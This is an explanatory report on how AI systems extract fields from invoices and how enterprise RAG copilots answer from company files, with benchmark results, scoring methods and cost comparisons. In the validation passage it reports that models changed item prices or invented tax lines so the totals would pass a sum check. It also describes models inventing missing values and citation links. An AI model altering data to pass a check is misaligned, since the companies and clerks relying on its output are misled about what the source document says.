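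Next, the model matches the text to the fields in the output schema. It can read every character correctly and still take a value from the wrong label, because an invoice may show a supplier number, a customer number and an account number in the same format. Zhang and colleagues describe a one-page healthcare payment notice from which GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, returned the heading "RECIPIENT NAME" as the patient's name. It also gave the second claim the first claim's amount, $716 instead of $696. To reduce such errors, Zhang and colleagues use schemas whose field descriptions include other names for the field, where to look for it and warnings about similar fields.

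The schema may also specify a standard format. If 03/11/2026 means 3 November, it should become 2026-11-03, but a model could read it as 11 March. Wang and colleagues found swapped days and months, and Canadian and Australian prices recorded as US dollars because the receipt showed only a dollar sign.

A model may also invent a value for the blank purchase order field. When a receipt had no invoice number, Gemini 3 Pro often made up a plausible one. It invented 516 values in the test, while a small model that the researchers had trained on similar receipts invented 248. The small model's most common mistake was leaving values out, which it did 849 times.

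Item lines add the problem of structure. A model can read each cell of a table correctly and put it in the wrong place:

- A heading that spans two columns can send a net price to the gross price field.
- A page break can separate the later rows from their headings.
- A cell with several pieces of information can come back as one long string.
- A long list can end early, with the last rows missing.

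Line items were the hardest part of the receipt test. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both now out of date, had F1 scores of 0.49 and 0.58 on line items, compared with 0.87 and 0.91 on fields that needed a standard format.

Finally, the system writes the JSON and a validator checks it. A company can add its own rules, such as checking that the item lines add up to the total. This should catch a missing line, but Wang and colleagues found that models sometimes changed an item's price, or added a tax line that wasn't on the receipt, to make the sum match. When a receipt showed no total, models sometimes calculated one. A check against the wholesaler's own order is safer because the model can't alter the order. Some products return a confidence score for each field, which can help a clerk decide what to check.

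### Scoring one invoice by hand

Benchmarks compare each extracted value with an answer key, but the definition of a match varies. Exact matching requires the two values to be identical. Tolerant matching allows a small difference in a number, and semantic matching allows different wording with the same meaning, usually with a language model as the judge.

The two unrelated benchmarks called ExtractBench score extracted values differently. In Contextual AI's benchmark, the schema gives a matching rule for each field. Zhang and colleagues use exact matching for almost everything, after converting common date formats and removing extra spaces. Their answer key can list alternative readings, but unless it does, the number 1000 doesn't match the text "1,000".

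The table shows scores for five fields from the Harbour Timber invoice. The scores under Contextual AI's rules assume semantic matching for the supplier, a tolerance of 0.1 percent for the total and exact matching for the other three fields.

| Field | Correct value | Extracted value | Contextual AI | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Harbour Timber Ltd | Harbour Timber Limited | Right | Wrong |
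| Invoice number | HT-1071 | HT-1077 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Date | 2026-11-03 | 2026-11-03 | Right | Right |
| Total | 480.00 | 480.10 | Right | Wrong |
| Purchase order | null | Key missing | Not specified | Right |

Zhang and colleagues treat a missing key as `null`, so the system gets credit for the blank purchase order and scores 2 out of 5, or 40 percent. Contextual AI treats a missing key as a separate state, which counts as an omission if the document contains a value. The paper does not specify how to score a missing key when the correct answer is `null`, so the result is 60 percent if that counts as wrong and 80 percent if it counts as right.

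Exact matching is too strict for the supplier name, because "Ltd" and "Limited" mean the same thing. But allowing small differences is too lenient for the total, because a payment of 480.10 won't match an invoice for 480.00.

If the system had filled the blank field with an invented number, both benchmarks would count it as an error. Contextual AI would also label it a hallucination, so a company can count invented values separately from omissions.

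Lists need one more step. Suppose the system misses the first of the three item lines.

| Line | On the invoice | Extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oak boards, 200 | Pine boards, 160 |
| 2 | Pine boards, 160 | Varnish, 120 |
| 3 | Varnish, 120 | |

Comparing the lines in order would mark every cell wrong, although both extracted lines are correct. Zhang and colleagues therefore use software that searches for the pairing with the fewest mismatched cells across the whole list. It matches pine with pine and varnish with varnish, which leaves four correct cells and two missing ones. Contextual AI uses a language model to pair the rows. Wang and colleagues compare the descriptions but reject any pair whose amounts differ by more than 0.05, so a line with a misread price can't match at all.

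Under the rules of Zhang and colleagues, the invoice's score combines the five single fields and the list. The invoice has 11 cells, 5 in single fields and 6 in the list. The system returned 9 cells, 5 in single fields and 4 in the list, and got 6 right, 2 in single fields and 4 in the list. Precision is 6/9, recall is 6/11 and F1 is 0.60. A wrong single field lowers precision and recall equally, so a large gap between them points to missing or extra rows.

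### From correct fields to correct documents

A high score per field can hide many faulty documents. If an invoice has 20 fields and the system gets each one right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that the whole invoice is right is:

0.99²⁰ = 0.818

If each invoice has 20 fields and each field independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 82 percent of invoices will be fully correct. In practice, errors often cluster on bad scans. At the same error rate, the share of fully correct invoices could be as low as 80 percent, if no invoice has more than one error, or as high as 99 percent, if all the errors fall on 1 percent of invoices.

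*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models and GPT-4o on 995 artificial emails, such as sick notes and requests to borrow equipment. Each email contained roughly five to nine values, and every model saw the output schema and an example. GPT-4o and the best open model, Gemma 3 27B, reached an F1 of 0.96 but got only about 52 percent of the emails completely right.

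The gap is larger than independent errors would produce, partly because this F1 score gives partial credit for nearly correct strings. The count of fully correct emails may also be too strict, because one field asks for a description of an IT problem, which a model can word in several acceptable ways. All the models are old, so newer ones would probably do better.

### How software forces valid JSON

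A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token it could write next. Constrained decoding limits which tokens the model can choose. Software converts the output schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which characters can follow which. At each step, the software blocks every token that would break the rules, and the model chooses from the rest.

Suppose the total on the invoice is blurred and the schema requires a number. For simplicity, treat each possible value as one token.

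| Next token | Model's probability | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| "unreadable" | 50% | Blocked |
| 480 | 30% | 60% |
| 430 | 20% | 40% |

The software divides each remaining probability by their sum, here 50 percent. Both 480 and 430 are valid numbers, so the grammar doesn't rule out the wrong one. It also blocked the only reply that would have warned the clerk. A blank field can cause the same problem. If the schema requires text for the purchase order, the model has to write something even when the field is blank, so the schema should allow `null` for any field that may be blank.

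Tenckhoff and colleagues compared only describing the schema in the prompt with also enforcing it in this way. The table totals the results across all models. The first and last columns count emails, while the middle two count individual mistakes, so one email can add several to those counts.

| Method | Fully correct | Wrong values or extra keys | Missing values or keys | No usable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
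| Schema in the prompt | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| Schema in the prompt and enforced | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

Enforcing the schema nearly eliminated unusable output and more than halved the number of missing values and keys. But it did not increase the number of fully correct emails, and the number of wrong values and extra keys rose by almost half. Some of these errors must come from emails that previously produced no usable output, which means enforcement replaced some obvious failures with errors that are easy to miss. Some models also got fewer emails completely right with enforcement. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, dropped from 433 to 364.

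### Contextual AI's test in February 2026

Contextual AI, a company that builds AI systems for businesses, tested six models on 35 PDF documents. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model received the document and a schema in a single request. People prepared the answer key, which took 56 hours for the seven financial reports alone.

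Of the 210 outputs, 107 were valid, or 51 percent. The share varied widely between the five schemas.

| Documents | Fields in schema | Average correct output, in tokens | Valid output | Fields passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 12 | 3,416 | 90% | 12.5% |
| Credit agreements | 13 | 883 | 67% | 56.3% |
| Research papers | 16 | 25,366 | 39% | 20.8% |
| Résumés | 31 | 3,222 | 62% | 18.4% |
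| Financial reports | 369 | 24,418 | 0% | 0% |

Output length seems to matter more than document length. The credit agreements averaged 137 pages, but the correct answers were short, and every model that could open the files produced valid output every time. The two Claude models failed because their service rejected the files for exceeding a page limit. The research papers had a small schema but needed a list of references, sometimes more than 100 per paper. Five schemas are too few to separate the effect of many fields from the effect of long output.

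The results look less serious given why the outputs were invalid. Of the 103 failures, 41 were empty replies, 31 had an extra comma before a closing bracket, 20 came from the page limit, 9 were cut off and 2 came from input that was too long. Simple software can remove the extra commas, which would have raised the share of valid output from 51 to 66 percent if those 31 outputs had no other fault. On the 369-field schema, 20 of the 42 failures had extra commas and 19 were empty replies.

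The accuracy figures also depend on which fields are counted. Only 4.6 percent of all fields passed, but 84 percent of the fields belonged to the 369-field schema, where none passed. Without that schema, 28.0 percent passed. Among valid outputs, 72.9 percent of fields passed, although those outputs probably came from the easier documents. Sports results scored low partly because the scoring of lists penalized differences in structure even where most individual values were right.

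Contextual AI then repeated the test with the providers' own structured output modes, which use constrained decoding. The share of valid output fell from 51 to 37 percent, though it should have risen. The main reason is that these modes support only some features of JSON Schema and reject schemas that are too large or complex. Every provider rejected the résumé schema, which accounted for 26 valid outputs in the first test and so for most of the total drop of 30. No model produced valid output for the 369-field schema in either test.

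The researchers also suggest that a strict grammar prevents a model from shortening its answer when it is running out of space, because it still has to write every required field. They did not test this explanation. They report that the mode lowered GPT-5's score on credit agreements from 86.9 to 70.0 percent. On research papers, it raised GPT-5's score from 0 to 32.3 percent and GPT-5.2's from 6.2 to 51.0 percent. Because the effect varies and a drop in accuracy is harder to notice than a rejected schema, a company should test its own schema in both modes.

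One remedy for large schemas is to show the model only the fields likely to matter for each document. *SchemaRAG* (2026) reports that this raised F1 by up to 8.8 percent on healthcare and online retail data and cut token costs by up to 48 percent. But the model can't fill in a field it isn't shown, even if the document contains it.

### LlamaIndex's test in July 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 systems on 370 documents of 67 types, totaling 4,869 pages. They work for LlamaIndex, which sells the top-ranked system, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus. The company launched the product together with the benchmark, according to its *Introducing ExtractBench*.

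They prepared the answer key in three ways. For long artificial lists, they created the data first and then the document, so they knew every value. For 169 scanned forms, a person checked each field. For the other real documents, they ran several extraction systems and accepted the values on which all of them agreed. Coding agents and people resolved the disagreements. If every system made the same mistake, the answer key could contain it.

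The table gives the F1 scores of seven systems. The two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, could open the file, write small programs to read it and correct their own output. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano had to answer in a single request. The other three are specialised extraction products.

| System | Up to 10 pages | More than 50 pages | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6% | 94.4% | 95.6% |
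| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 95.7% | 78.9% | 93.6% |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 94.2% | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 90.1% | 88.1% | 87.1% |
| Extend Max Context | 92.0% | 51.3% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9% | 27.9% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 77.4% | 35.8% | 74.9% |

On long documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 83.7 percent but a recall of 26.5 percent. Most of the values it returned were right, but it left out most of the rows. This error is dangerous for the wholesaler because a clerk who checks a few extracted lines from a long price list will probably find most of them correct. Counting the rows would reveal the missing ones.

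Coding agents can avoid some of these omissions by writing a program that goes through a table row by row. On tables with more than a thousand rows, Claude Code scored 87.8 percent and Codex 78.9 percent, while every model that answered in a single request scored below 10 percent. Across all documents, GPT-5.5 scored 88.7 percent in a single request and 93.6 percent as part of Codex.

Agents can still fail on poor scans. Codex scored only 81.0 percent on rotated and degraded copies. In one list of names and addresses, it removed the spaces between words and garbled the email addresses.

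The scores also combine silent errors with visible failures, because a document that a system fails to return counts as zero, even though a company can send that document to a clerk. Claude Code returned nothing for 34 documents, mostly because their schemas were too large for the test setup. Excluding those documents, its average is about 96 percent, close to that of Agentic Plus. The same calculation gives about 90 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The missing documents may have been harder than average, which would make these figures somewhat too high.

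The results for long documents come from only 20 files, three of which are degraded copies of others. Zhang and colleagues also ran Codex with low reasoning effort, so a higher setting might have narrowed its gap to the top product.

### Finding the value on the page

Zhang and colleagues also tested the source locations that the systems returned, at two levels. The easier test requires a correct value and the right page. The harder one requires a correct value and a box around the right words, which must overlap sufficiently with a box in the answer key:

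overlap = area the boxes share / total area they cover

The overlap must be at least 0.5. Two boxes of the same size meet this threshold if one is shifted to the right of the other by no more than a third of the box's width.

| Product | Right page | Right words |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 84.9% | 46.4% |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 71.7% | 43.3% |
| Extend Max Context | 48.9% | 25.1% |
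| Datalab | 48.5% | 2.0% |

Even the best product placed fewer than half of its boxes accurately enough to pass the test. A box that narrowly fails may still help a clerk, who can look at the next word. On a dense form, though, the next word could belong to a different field.

The coding agents and general models scored zero because they returned no locations. The instructions didn't ask for any, so the result doesn't show how well they could have given them. The answer key may also favour one product. For the scanned forms, an extraction system proposed each box and a person accepted or corrected it, so a system that draws boxes in the same style could have an advantage.

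### The cost per page

LlamaIndex's Agentic Plus cost an average of 8.1 cents per page at July 2026 list prices, compared with 16.2 cents for Claude Code, 27.8 for Codex and 34.4 for Reducto. Gemini 3.5 Flash cost 1 cent. In its announcement of a public leaderboard, LlamaIndex calculates that a million pages would cost $81,000 with Agentic Plus and $278,000 with Codex.

That comparison is misleading for long documents. The averages give a one-page form the same weight as a 100-page report, and the agents have a high fixed cost per document. Codex cost 35.8 cents per page on short documents but only 4.3 cents on long ones, compared with 7.5 cents for Agentic Plus on long documents. Weighting the published averages by the number of pages in each length group gives roughly 12 cents per page for Codex and 8 cents for both Claude Code and Agentic Plus. For a company that mostly processes one-page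 invoices, the original averages are closer to the real cost.

### Rankings from rival sellers

Extend, whose product scored 51.3 percent on LlamaIndex's long documents, has its own benchmark, *LongArray-Extract* (Reyhan, Bajor and Hao, 2026). It tested products in June 2026 on 45 documents with lists of up to 2,200 rows. Extend MAX, the company's product, came first with 99.2 percent. LlamaParse Agentic, an earlier LlamaIndex product, scored 34.7 percent.

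Extend and LlamaIndex each ranked their own product first, well ahead of the other's. The rankings could both be honest, because the documents differ and each company knows best how to configure its own product. Reducto, which belongs to neither company, came second both times, with 97.4 percent in Extend's test and 92.0 percent on LlamaIndex's long documents. Those scores are better evidence of Reducto's accuracy on long lists than either company's score is for its own product, but Reducto was also the most expensive system in LlamaIndex's test.

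Both sellers say that general models given a single request often return valid JSON with rows missing. In Extend's test, GPT-5.5 returned output for all 45 documents but scored only 31.6 percent.

### What improved between February and July

The clearest progress was on large schemas. In February, no model produced valid output for a schema with 369 fields. In July, Codex and Agentic Plus returned output for all 18 tax returns, whose schemas had more than 1,300 fields. On the 35 documents with schemas of more than 150 fields, Codex scored 90.3 percent and Agentic Plus 89.4 percent. These scores don't mean that the systems found over a thousand values, because many fields on a tax return are blank and Zhang and colleagues give credit for each correct `null`.

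Structured output modes still had limits. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which ran in such a mode, returned nothing for any of the 35 documents, even those with only 152 fields.

The overall scores of the two benchmarks are not comparable because none of the six models from February is among the 14 systems tested in July, and the tests differ in other ways.

| | Contextual AI | LlamaIndex |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 35 PDFs, no handwriting | 370, including scans and handwriting |
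| Systems | Models in a single request | Models, coding agents and extraction products |
| Matching | Different rules for each field | Almost always exact |
| Average | Every field counts equally | Every document counts equally |

The last difference alone has a large effect. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in February, passed 6.9 percent of all fields. If every document had counted equally, as in LlamaIndex's test, the same answers would have scored about 39 percent.

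## Answers drawn from company documents

A copilot receives only a question and has to find the right document before answering, whereas an extraction system receives an invoice together with the list of fields to fill. When an employee asks how much she can spend on a hotel, the answer may be in the travel policy, in an email that changes the policy, or nowhere in the company's files.

### From the question to a cited answer

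A RAG system splits the company's files into passages and searches the ones the employee has permission to see. It often ranks the results again, then has the language model write an answer from the best passages. The model or a separate program then adds the citations.

Splitting documents into passages can cause mistakes by separating a rule from its conditions. *OrbitAI* (Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues, 2026) uses passages of up to 1,000 words and repeats 50 words between neighbours, so that a sentence at the edge stays whole in at least one of them. A short overlap doesn't always help. If the heading "Hotel limits until December 2025" falls in one passage and the table of limits in the next, the search may fetch only the table, leaving the model without the date that shows the limits have expired.

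The table shows four ways in which the employee can end up with a wrong limit.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The search misses the right passage | The limit is in the travel policy, but the search returns an old chat message about a 110-euro hotel |
| The model uses a similar document | The search returns the policies for sales staff and for drivers, and the copilot gives a saleswoman the drivers' limit |
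| The sources disagree | The policy sets a limit of 140 euros, and a later email raises it to 160 |
| No document has the answer | The policy covers only Europe, but the copilot gives the European limit for a trip to Japan |

Any of these answers can be fluent and carry a link.

### When the search misses the right passage

*MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates a workplace with 30 projects based on public papers and reports. It has 1,613 questions about 7,140 records, which include chat messages, emails, meeting notes, slides and charts. When a simulated employee corrects a figure, the older records stay in the files, as they do in many real companies.

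For each question, a search model fetched 10, 50 or 100 records, and the tested model answered from them. The table compares a small open model with the strongest of the ten models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which has since been superseded.

| Records fetched | Needed evidence found | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41.3% | 52.6% | 23.6% |
| 50 | 57.0% | 68.0% | 25.0% |
| 100 | 64.8% | 75.9% | 22.2% |

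Even with 100 records, the search found only about two thirds of the evidence. A search model four times as large added at most 2.6 percentage points. Fetching more records helped GPT-5.6 Sol a great deal, but the small model could not use the extra records. So a company that fetches more passages to improve its copilot also needs a model that can use them.

Questions that draw on several records were harder. With ten records fetched, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 83.3 percent of questions correctly when one written record was enough, and 51.5 percent when the question needed two or more. For charts and other images, the figures were 52.9 and 27.5 percent. Lee and colleagues see the drop as a weakness in combining evidence. But part of it must come from the search, because a question that needs three records fails if the search finds only two.

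A copilot sometimes fails because it can't search the place where the information is kept. Gupta and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, on a tiny artificial workplace with three documents, 16 tasks and 16 chat messages. On 80 questions, it scored 60 percent when it could search only the documents and 86 percent when it could also look up tasks and messages. On questions that needed at least two kinds of source, the score rose from 41 to 84 percent. The workplace held so little material that the test doesn't measure how well a model can find one passage among thousands.

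### When the model uses a similar document

Companies keep many documents that differ only in a date or a few figures, such as quarterly reports and contract revisions. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) describes an experiment on such documents. The AI company Seekr tested two older open models with 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements.

| Material the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
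|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Whatever a search of all statements returned | 37.1% | 30.4% |

In the second row, the model was always given the right statement, so the search can't explain the drop. Llama gave eight fewer correct answers and Qwen four fewer. A drop of four out of 80 could be chance, but Seekr also traced which source influenced each answer and found cases where the model had relied on one from the wrong year.

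The last row shows a much larger problem. Most of the errors there came from the search, which often picked the wrong statement. The results for users were also somewhat worse than 37.1 and 30.4 percent, because these figures leave out the questions the models didn't answer.

Statements from two years use nearly the same words, so searching by meaning does little to distinguish them. If the files are reliably labeled by year and document type, software can limit the search to the right year before comparing any text. This would address both problems, although Seekr's experiment did not test it.

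### When the sources disagree

A copilot that finds both the 140-euro policy and the email raising the limit to 160 should mention both, or at least explain why it used one of them. If it gives one number without explanation, the employee won't learn that the documents give two limits, just as a manager may not learn that "November sales" can mean two things.

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how often models notice such contradictions. The researchers, who work for China Mobile, took 491 real questions from company RAG systems in fields such as energy, law and medicine, and used them to build 983 cases with flawed search results. The results contained irrelevant documents in 447 cases, lacked the answer in 227 and contradicted each other in 309. Gaps and contradictions are rare in the original logs, so the researchers created many artificially.

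They tested 13 models, most of them from 2025. The table shows how often some of the models recognised a contradiction.

| Model | Contradictions recognised |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, with step-by-step reasoning | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, without | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5% |

Even the best model missed more than half. All 13 models did significantly better on cases where the prompt contained rules for handling the evidence, such as an instruction to cite both sources when they conflict. The cases with and without such rules were different, so this was not a controlled experiment, but adding a rule costs a company almost nothing.

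A model given a long list of rules can follow most of them and still break at least one in most answers. On the cases with irrelevant documents, the best model met 83.8 percent of the individual instructions but followed all of them in only 26.8 percent of its answers. If a model met each instruction 83.8 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all of them in 29 percent of answers when given seven instructions and in 24 percent when given eight.

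Newer models also struggle with contradictions. In MMEnterprise-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 36.3 percent of the questions about conflicting sources correctly with ten records and 55.2 percent with 50. In one example, a revised memo corrected the number of interviews from 43 to 34 and added a row with the value 23, while an older page still gave 32. The question asked for the value in the new row, but GPT-5.6 Sol gave the number of interviews, 34.

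Deleting old versions of documents would remove some contradictions, but users sometimes need the old versions. Another question asked what a deadline had been just before it moved from 1 September to 2 September, and the model answered 2 September. On questions about earlier versions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.5 percent with ten records and 56.1 percent with 50.

Dates are the most obvious clue to whether a document is current, but the model doesn't always receive them. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) describes DRQA, a test built from 568 invented facts about companies, such as a grocery chain that cut food waste by 8 percent. For each fact, the model receives a correct document, an outdated one, a false one and an irrelevant one. The outdated document reads as if it were current and has no "archived" label. The software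 stores each document's date but doesn't show it to the model, which sees only dates that happen to appear in the text. A company can avoid this problem by giving the model the date and version of every passage.

Li and colleagues, some of whom work for the software company ServiceNow, propose a different remedy. They ask the model separately whether each document contains enough information to answer the question. While the model writes the answer, the method favours documents that get a clear yes and that lead to a confident choice of the next word. The method gave the best results in 28 of 30 comparisons. The yes-or-no check should filter out irrelevant documents well, but it can't show that a hotel limit has changed, because an outdated policy also contains enough information to answer a question about the limit.

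### When no document has the answer

If the travel policy doesn't cover Japan, the copilot should decline to give a limit. On the 227 EnterpriseRAG cases without sufficient evidence, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, declined only 42.7 percent of the time. The smaller Qwen3-30B, run without step-by-step reasoning, declined 6.6 percent of the time. Rules in the prompt helped much less with missing evidence than with contradictions, and the improvement was significant for only two of the 13 models. Miao and colleagues suggest this is because contradictions are visible in the text, whereas to notice a gap the model must judge whether related passages are enough to answer the question.

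Newer models do well when missing information is easier to recognise. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, a test that the analyst firm AIMultiple updated in August 2026, includes 204 questions about figures that a long document does not contain. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing a figure 98.1 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6 percent, but Claude Opus 4.8 only 81.4 percent. Claude Fable 5, which ran as an agent, scored 100 percent. These results are encouraging for simple lookups, but they don't show how often the same models wrongly decline a question that a document does answer.

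### Why the best model overall can be worse at declining

In MMEnterprise-Bench with ten records, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy overall, while Gemini 3.8 Flash was far better at recognising unanswerable questions.

| Model | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.9% | 65.5% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.3% | 87.4% | 47.6% |

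The first column follows from the published scores for each type of question. The ranking by overall accuracy depends on the mix of questions. Only 87 of the 1,613 questions are unanswerable, so Flash's 19 additional correct refusals add 1.2 points to its overall score. GPT-5.6 Sol gains more by answering about 100 more of the other questions correctly. If more than about 23 percent of the questions were unanswerable and the models performed equally well on each type, Flash would have the higher overall accuracy.

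The two scores also reward different behaviour. A cautious model declines more often, which helps on unanswerable questions and hurts on answerable ones. With only ten records, the search often misses the evidence for an answerable question. The cautious model may then be right to decline, given the records it has, but the benchmark still counts the refusal as wrong. A wrong guess would score no lower, because overall accuracy treats a refusal and a wrong answer alike.

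When Gupta and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite no documents at all, it recognised every unanswerable question but scored only 23 percent overall. A score on unanswerable questions therefore means little without the score on answerable ones.

With 50 records, GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 72.4 percent on the unanswerable questions and Flash fell to 74.7 percent, which narrowed the gap between the two leading models to two questions. More records probably contain more passages that almost answer the question and make the model more likely to answer from them. A company should run this test with the number of passages its own copilot fetches.

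### Supported answers and correct answers

Researchers often score RAG answers by faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose the travel policy limits hotel costs to 140 euros a night, including breakfast, and lets managers approve a higher amount in advance. The copilot's answer contains four claims.

| Claim in the answer | Supported by the policy |
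|---|---|
| The limit is 140 euros a night | Yes |
| The limit includes breakfast | Yes |
| A manager can approve more in advance | Yes |
| The limit is the same in every country | No |

The policy supports three of the four claims, so faithfulness is 3/4, or 0.75. The fourth claim may still be true, but it lowers the score because the employee couldn't confirm it from the policy.

Now suppose the copilot leaves out the fourth claim, but the company raised the limit to 160 euros last month and nobody updated the file. Faithfulness is 1.0, but the copilot gives the employee the wrong limit. Faithfulness measures how well the answer matches its source, so it doesn't detect errors in the source.

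AI tools also repeat errors from official sources. GDELT Project's *The Declaration Of Independence, NARA & The Limits Of "Authoritative" AI Search* describes a January 2026 press release from the US National Archives that contained an error about an engraved copy of the Declaration of Independence. AI search tools repeated the error because they treated the archive as an authority. A company's policy pages have the same kind of authority for its copilot.

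Faithfulness also ignores omissions. If the copilot replied only that breakfast is included, the answer would be perfectly faithful and nearly useless. Miao and colleagues therefore calculate a second score, answer coverage, which gives more weight to the main facts:

coverage = 0.7 × share of core facts included + 0.3 × share of supporting facts included

If the 140-euro limit is the only core fact and the other two supported claims are supporting facts, the reply about breakfast has a coverage of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1/2, or 0.15. On the cases with irrelevant documents, the 13 models' average faithfulness ranged from 63.9 to 76.8 percent, and their average coverage ranged from 56.4 to 68.5 percent.

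### What a citation has to do

A citation can fail even when the answer is correct. For the hotel answer, there are three things to check:

- The citation has to be present and lead to a real document.
- The document has to be relevant. The travel policy is, and the policy on company cars isn't.
- The cited text has to support the claim. A link to the travel policy doesn't help if the 140-euro limit comes from somewhere else.

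Bloomberg had these problems with its own assistant. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long pilot in which 55 employees asked a standard RAG assistant roughly 4,000 questions. Some of the assistant's links were plausible addresses that didn't belong to any document the search had found. Others led to a real document that didn't contain the cited information. Even when the document was right, the relevant lines could be hard to find on a long page.

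The team then built EvidenT, which checks the evidence before it writes the answer:

1. A language model copies relevant passages word for word from the retrieved documents and records the address of each document.
2. Software lists every run of five consecutive words in a passage and calculates the share that also appears in the document at that address.
3. If the share is above 0.7, the software keeps the passage. If it is lower but above zero, the software keeps only the matching part. If nothing matches, it looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents and corrects the address, or drops the passage if it finds no match.
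4. A second model call writes the answer from the remaining passages and cites a source for each sentence. A click on the citation opens the document at the highlighted text.

Suppose the model copies "Employees may spend up to 140 euros a night on a hotel" from a policy with a limit of 160. The 12-word sentence has eight runs of five words, and five of them contain the wrong number. The share of runs that match the policy is therefore 3/8, or 0.375, and the software cuts out the part with the number. In a 60-word passage, the same mistake affects only five of 56 runs, so the share is 0.91 and the wrong number stays in. A separate check that every number in a passage also appears in the document would catch many of these cases.

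Kabra and colleagues tested EvidenT with two open models on about 500 questions from the pilot. They compared it with a prompt for citations and a stricter prompt for a citation after every sentence.

| Method | Cites a document chosen by experts, 8B / 70B model | Contains an invalid link, 8B / 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for citations | 52% / 73% | 31% / 18% |
| Prompt for a citation after every sentence | 47% / 71% | 54% / 23% |
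| EvidenT | 77% / 93% | 0% / 0% |

Asking for more citations made the smaller model invent more links. EvidenT invented none, as its design should ensure, because every passage carries the address of a retrieved document. The other column, which the paper calls "groundedness", is weaker evidence than that name suggests. An answer passes if it cites at least one document that experts had selected for the question, even if some of the answer's claims are false.

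EvidenT's answers also consist almost entirely of copied text. About 98 percent of the ten-word sequences in them appeared in the cited documents, compared with 27 to 33 percent for the other two methods. Copying suits questions about rules and procedures, but Kabra and colleagues don't recommend the method for answers that have to combine or interpret sources.

Bloomberg later used the system for five months with more than 200 employees. Positive ratings were 28 percent higher, in relative terms, than for the earlier assistant, and answers took about 12 seconds instead of 10. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the assistant and its group of users may have influenced the ratings.

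### How well automatic judges agree with people

Ordinary software can run EvidenT's check. Judging whether a passage supports a reworded claim is harder, and paying people to read thousands of answers is expensive, so most benchmarks use a language model as a judge. The judge receives the passages and the answer, and often splits the answer into claims and checks each one against the passages. Some companies instead train a smaller model to score the whole answer between 0 and 1.

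Two tests of such judges came to very different results. Miao and colleagues compared their judge, Kimi K2 Thinking, with experts on 150 cases. They agreed in 88 percent. Some agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report kappa:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if two judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.77 between the model and the experts, not far below the 0.85 among the experts. It was 0.93 for recognising whether an answer had identified a contradiction.

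The second test concerns FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google DeepMind (2024) launched with 1,719 requests about documents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, in which two judges decide whether the document supports every claim in an answer. The Google team compared several candidate judges with human ratings on 320 answers. People had accepted 252 of these and found at least one unsupported claim in each of the other 68. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

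| Judge | Faulty answers caught, of 68 | Good answers rejected, of 252 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, original prompt | 10 | 3 | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 33 | 42 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 46 | 69 | 71.6% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people most often because it accepted nearly every answer and most of the answers were good. A judge that accepted all 320 answers would agree with people 79 percent of the time. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for good and faulty answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 65.3 percent and GPT-5 scored 65.2 percent, and they became the judges of the current version.

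Even so, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half of the faulty answers, and GPT-5 rejected more than a quarter of the good ones. Their agreement with people, measured by kappa, was only about 0.3. The task is probably much harder than noticing whether an answer mentions a contradiction, because one unsupported claim anywhere in a long answer makes the whole answer faulty.

Errors in the two directions only partly cancel out. People accepted 79 percent of the 320 answers, while the two judges would have given an average score of 70 percent. A score from such a judge can still be useful for comparing models if the judge makes the same mistakes with all of them, but it's a poor estimate of how many answers are faulty and can't guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

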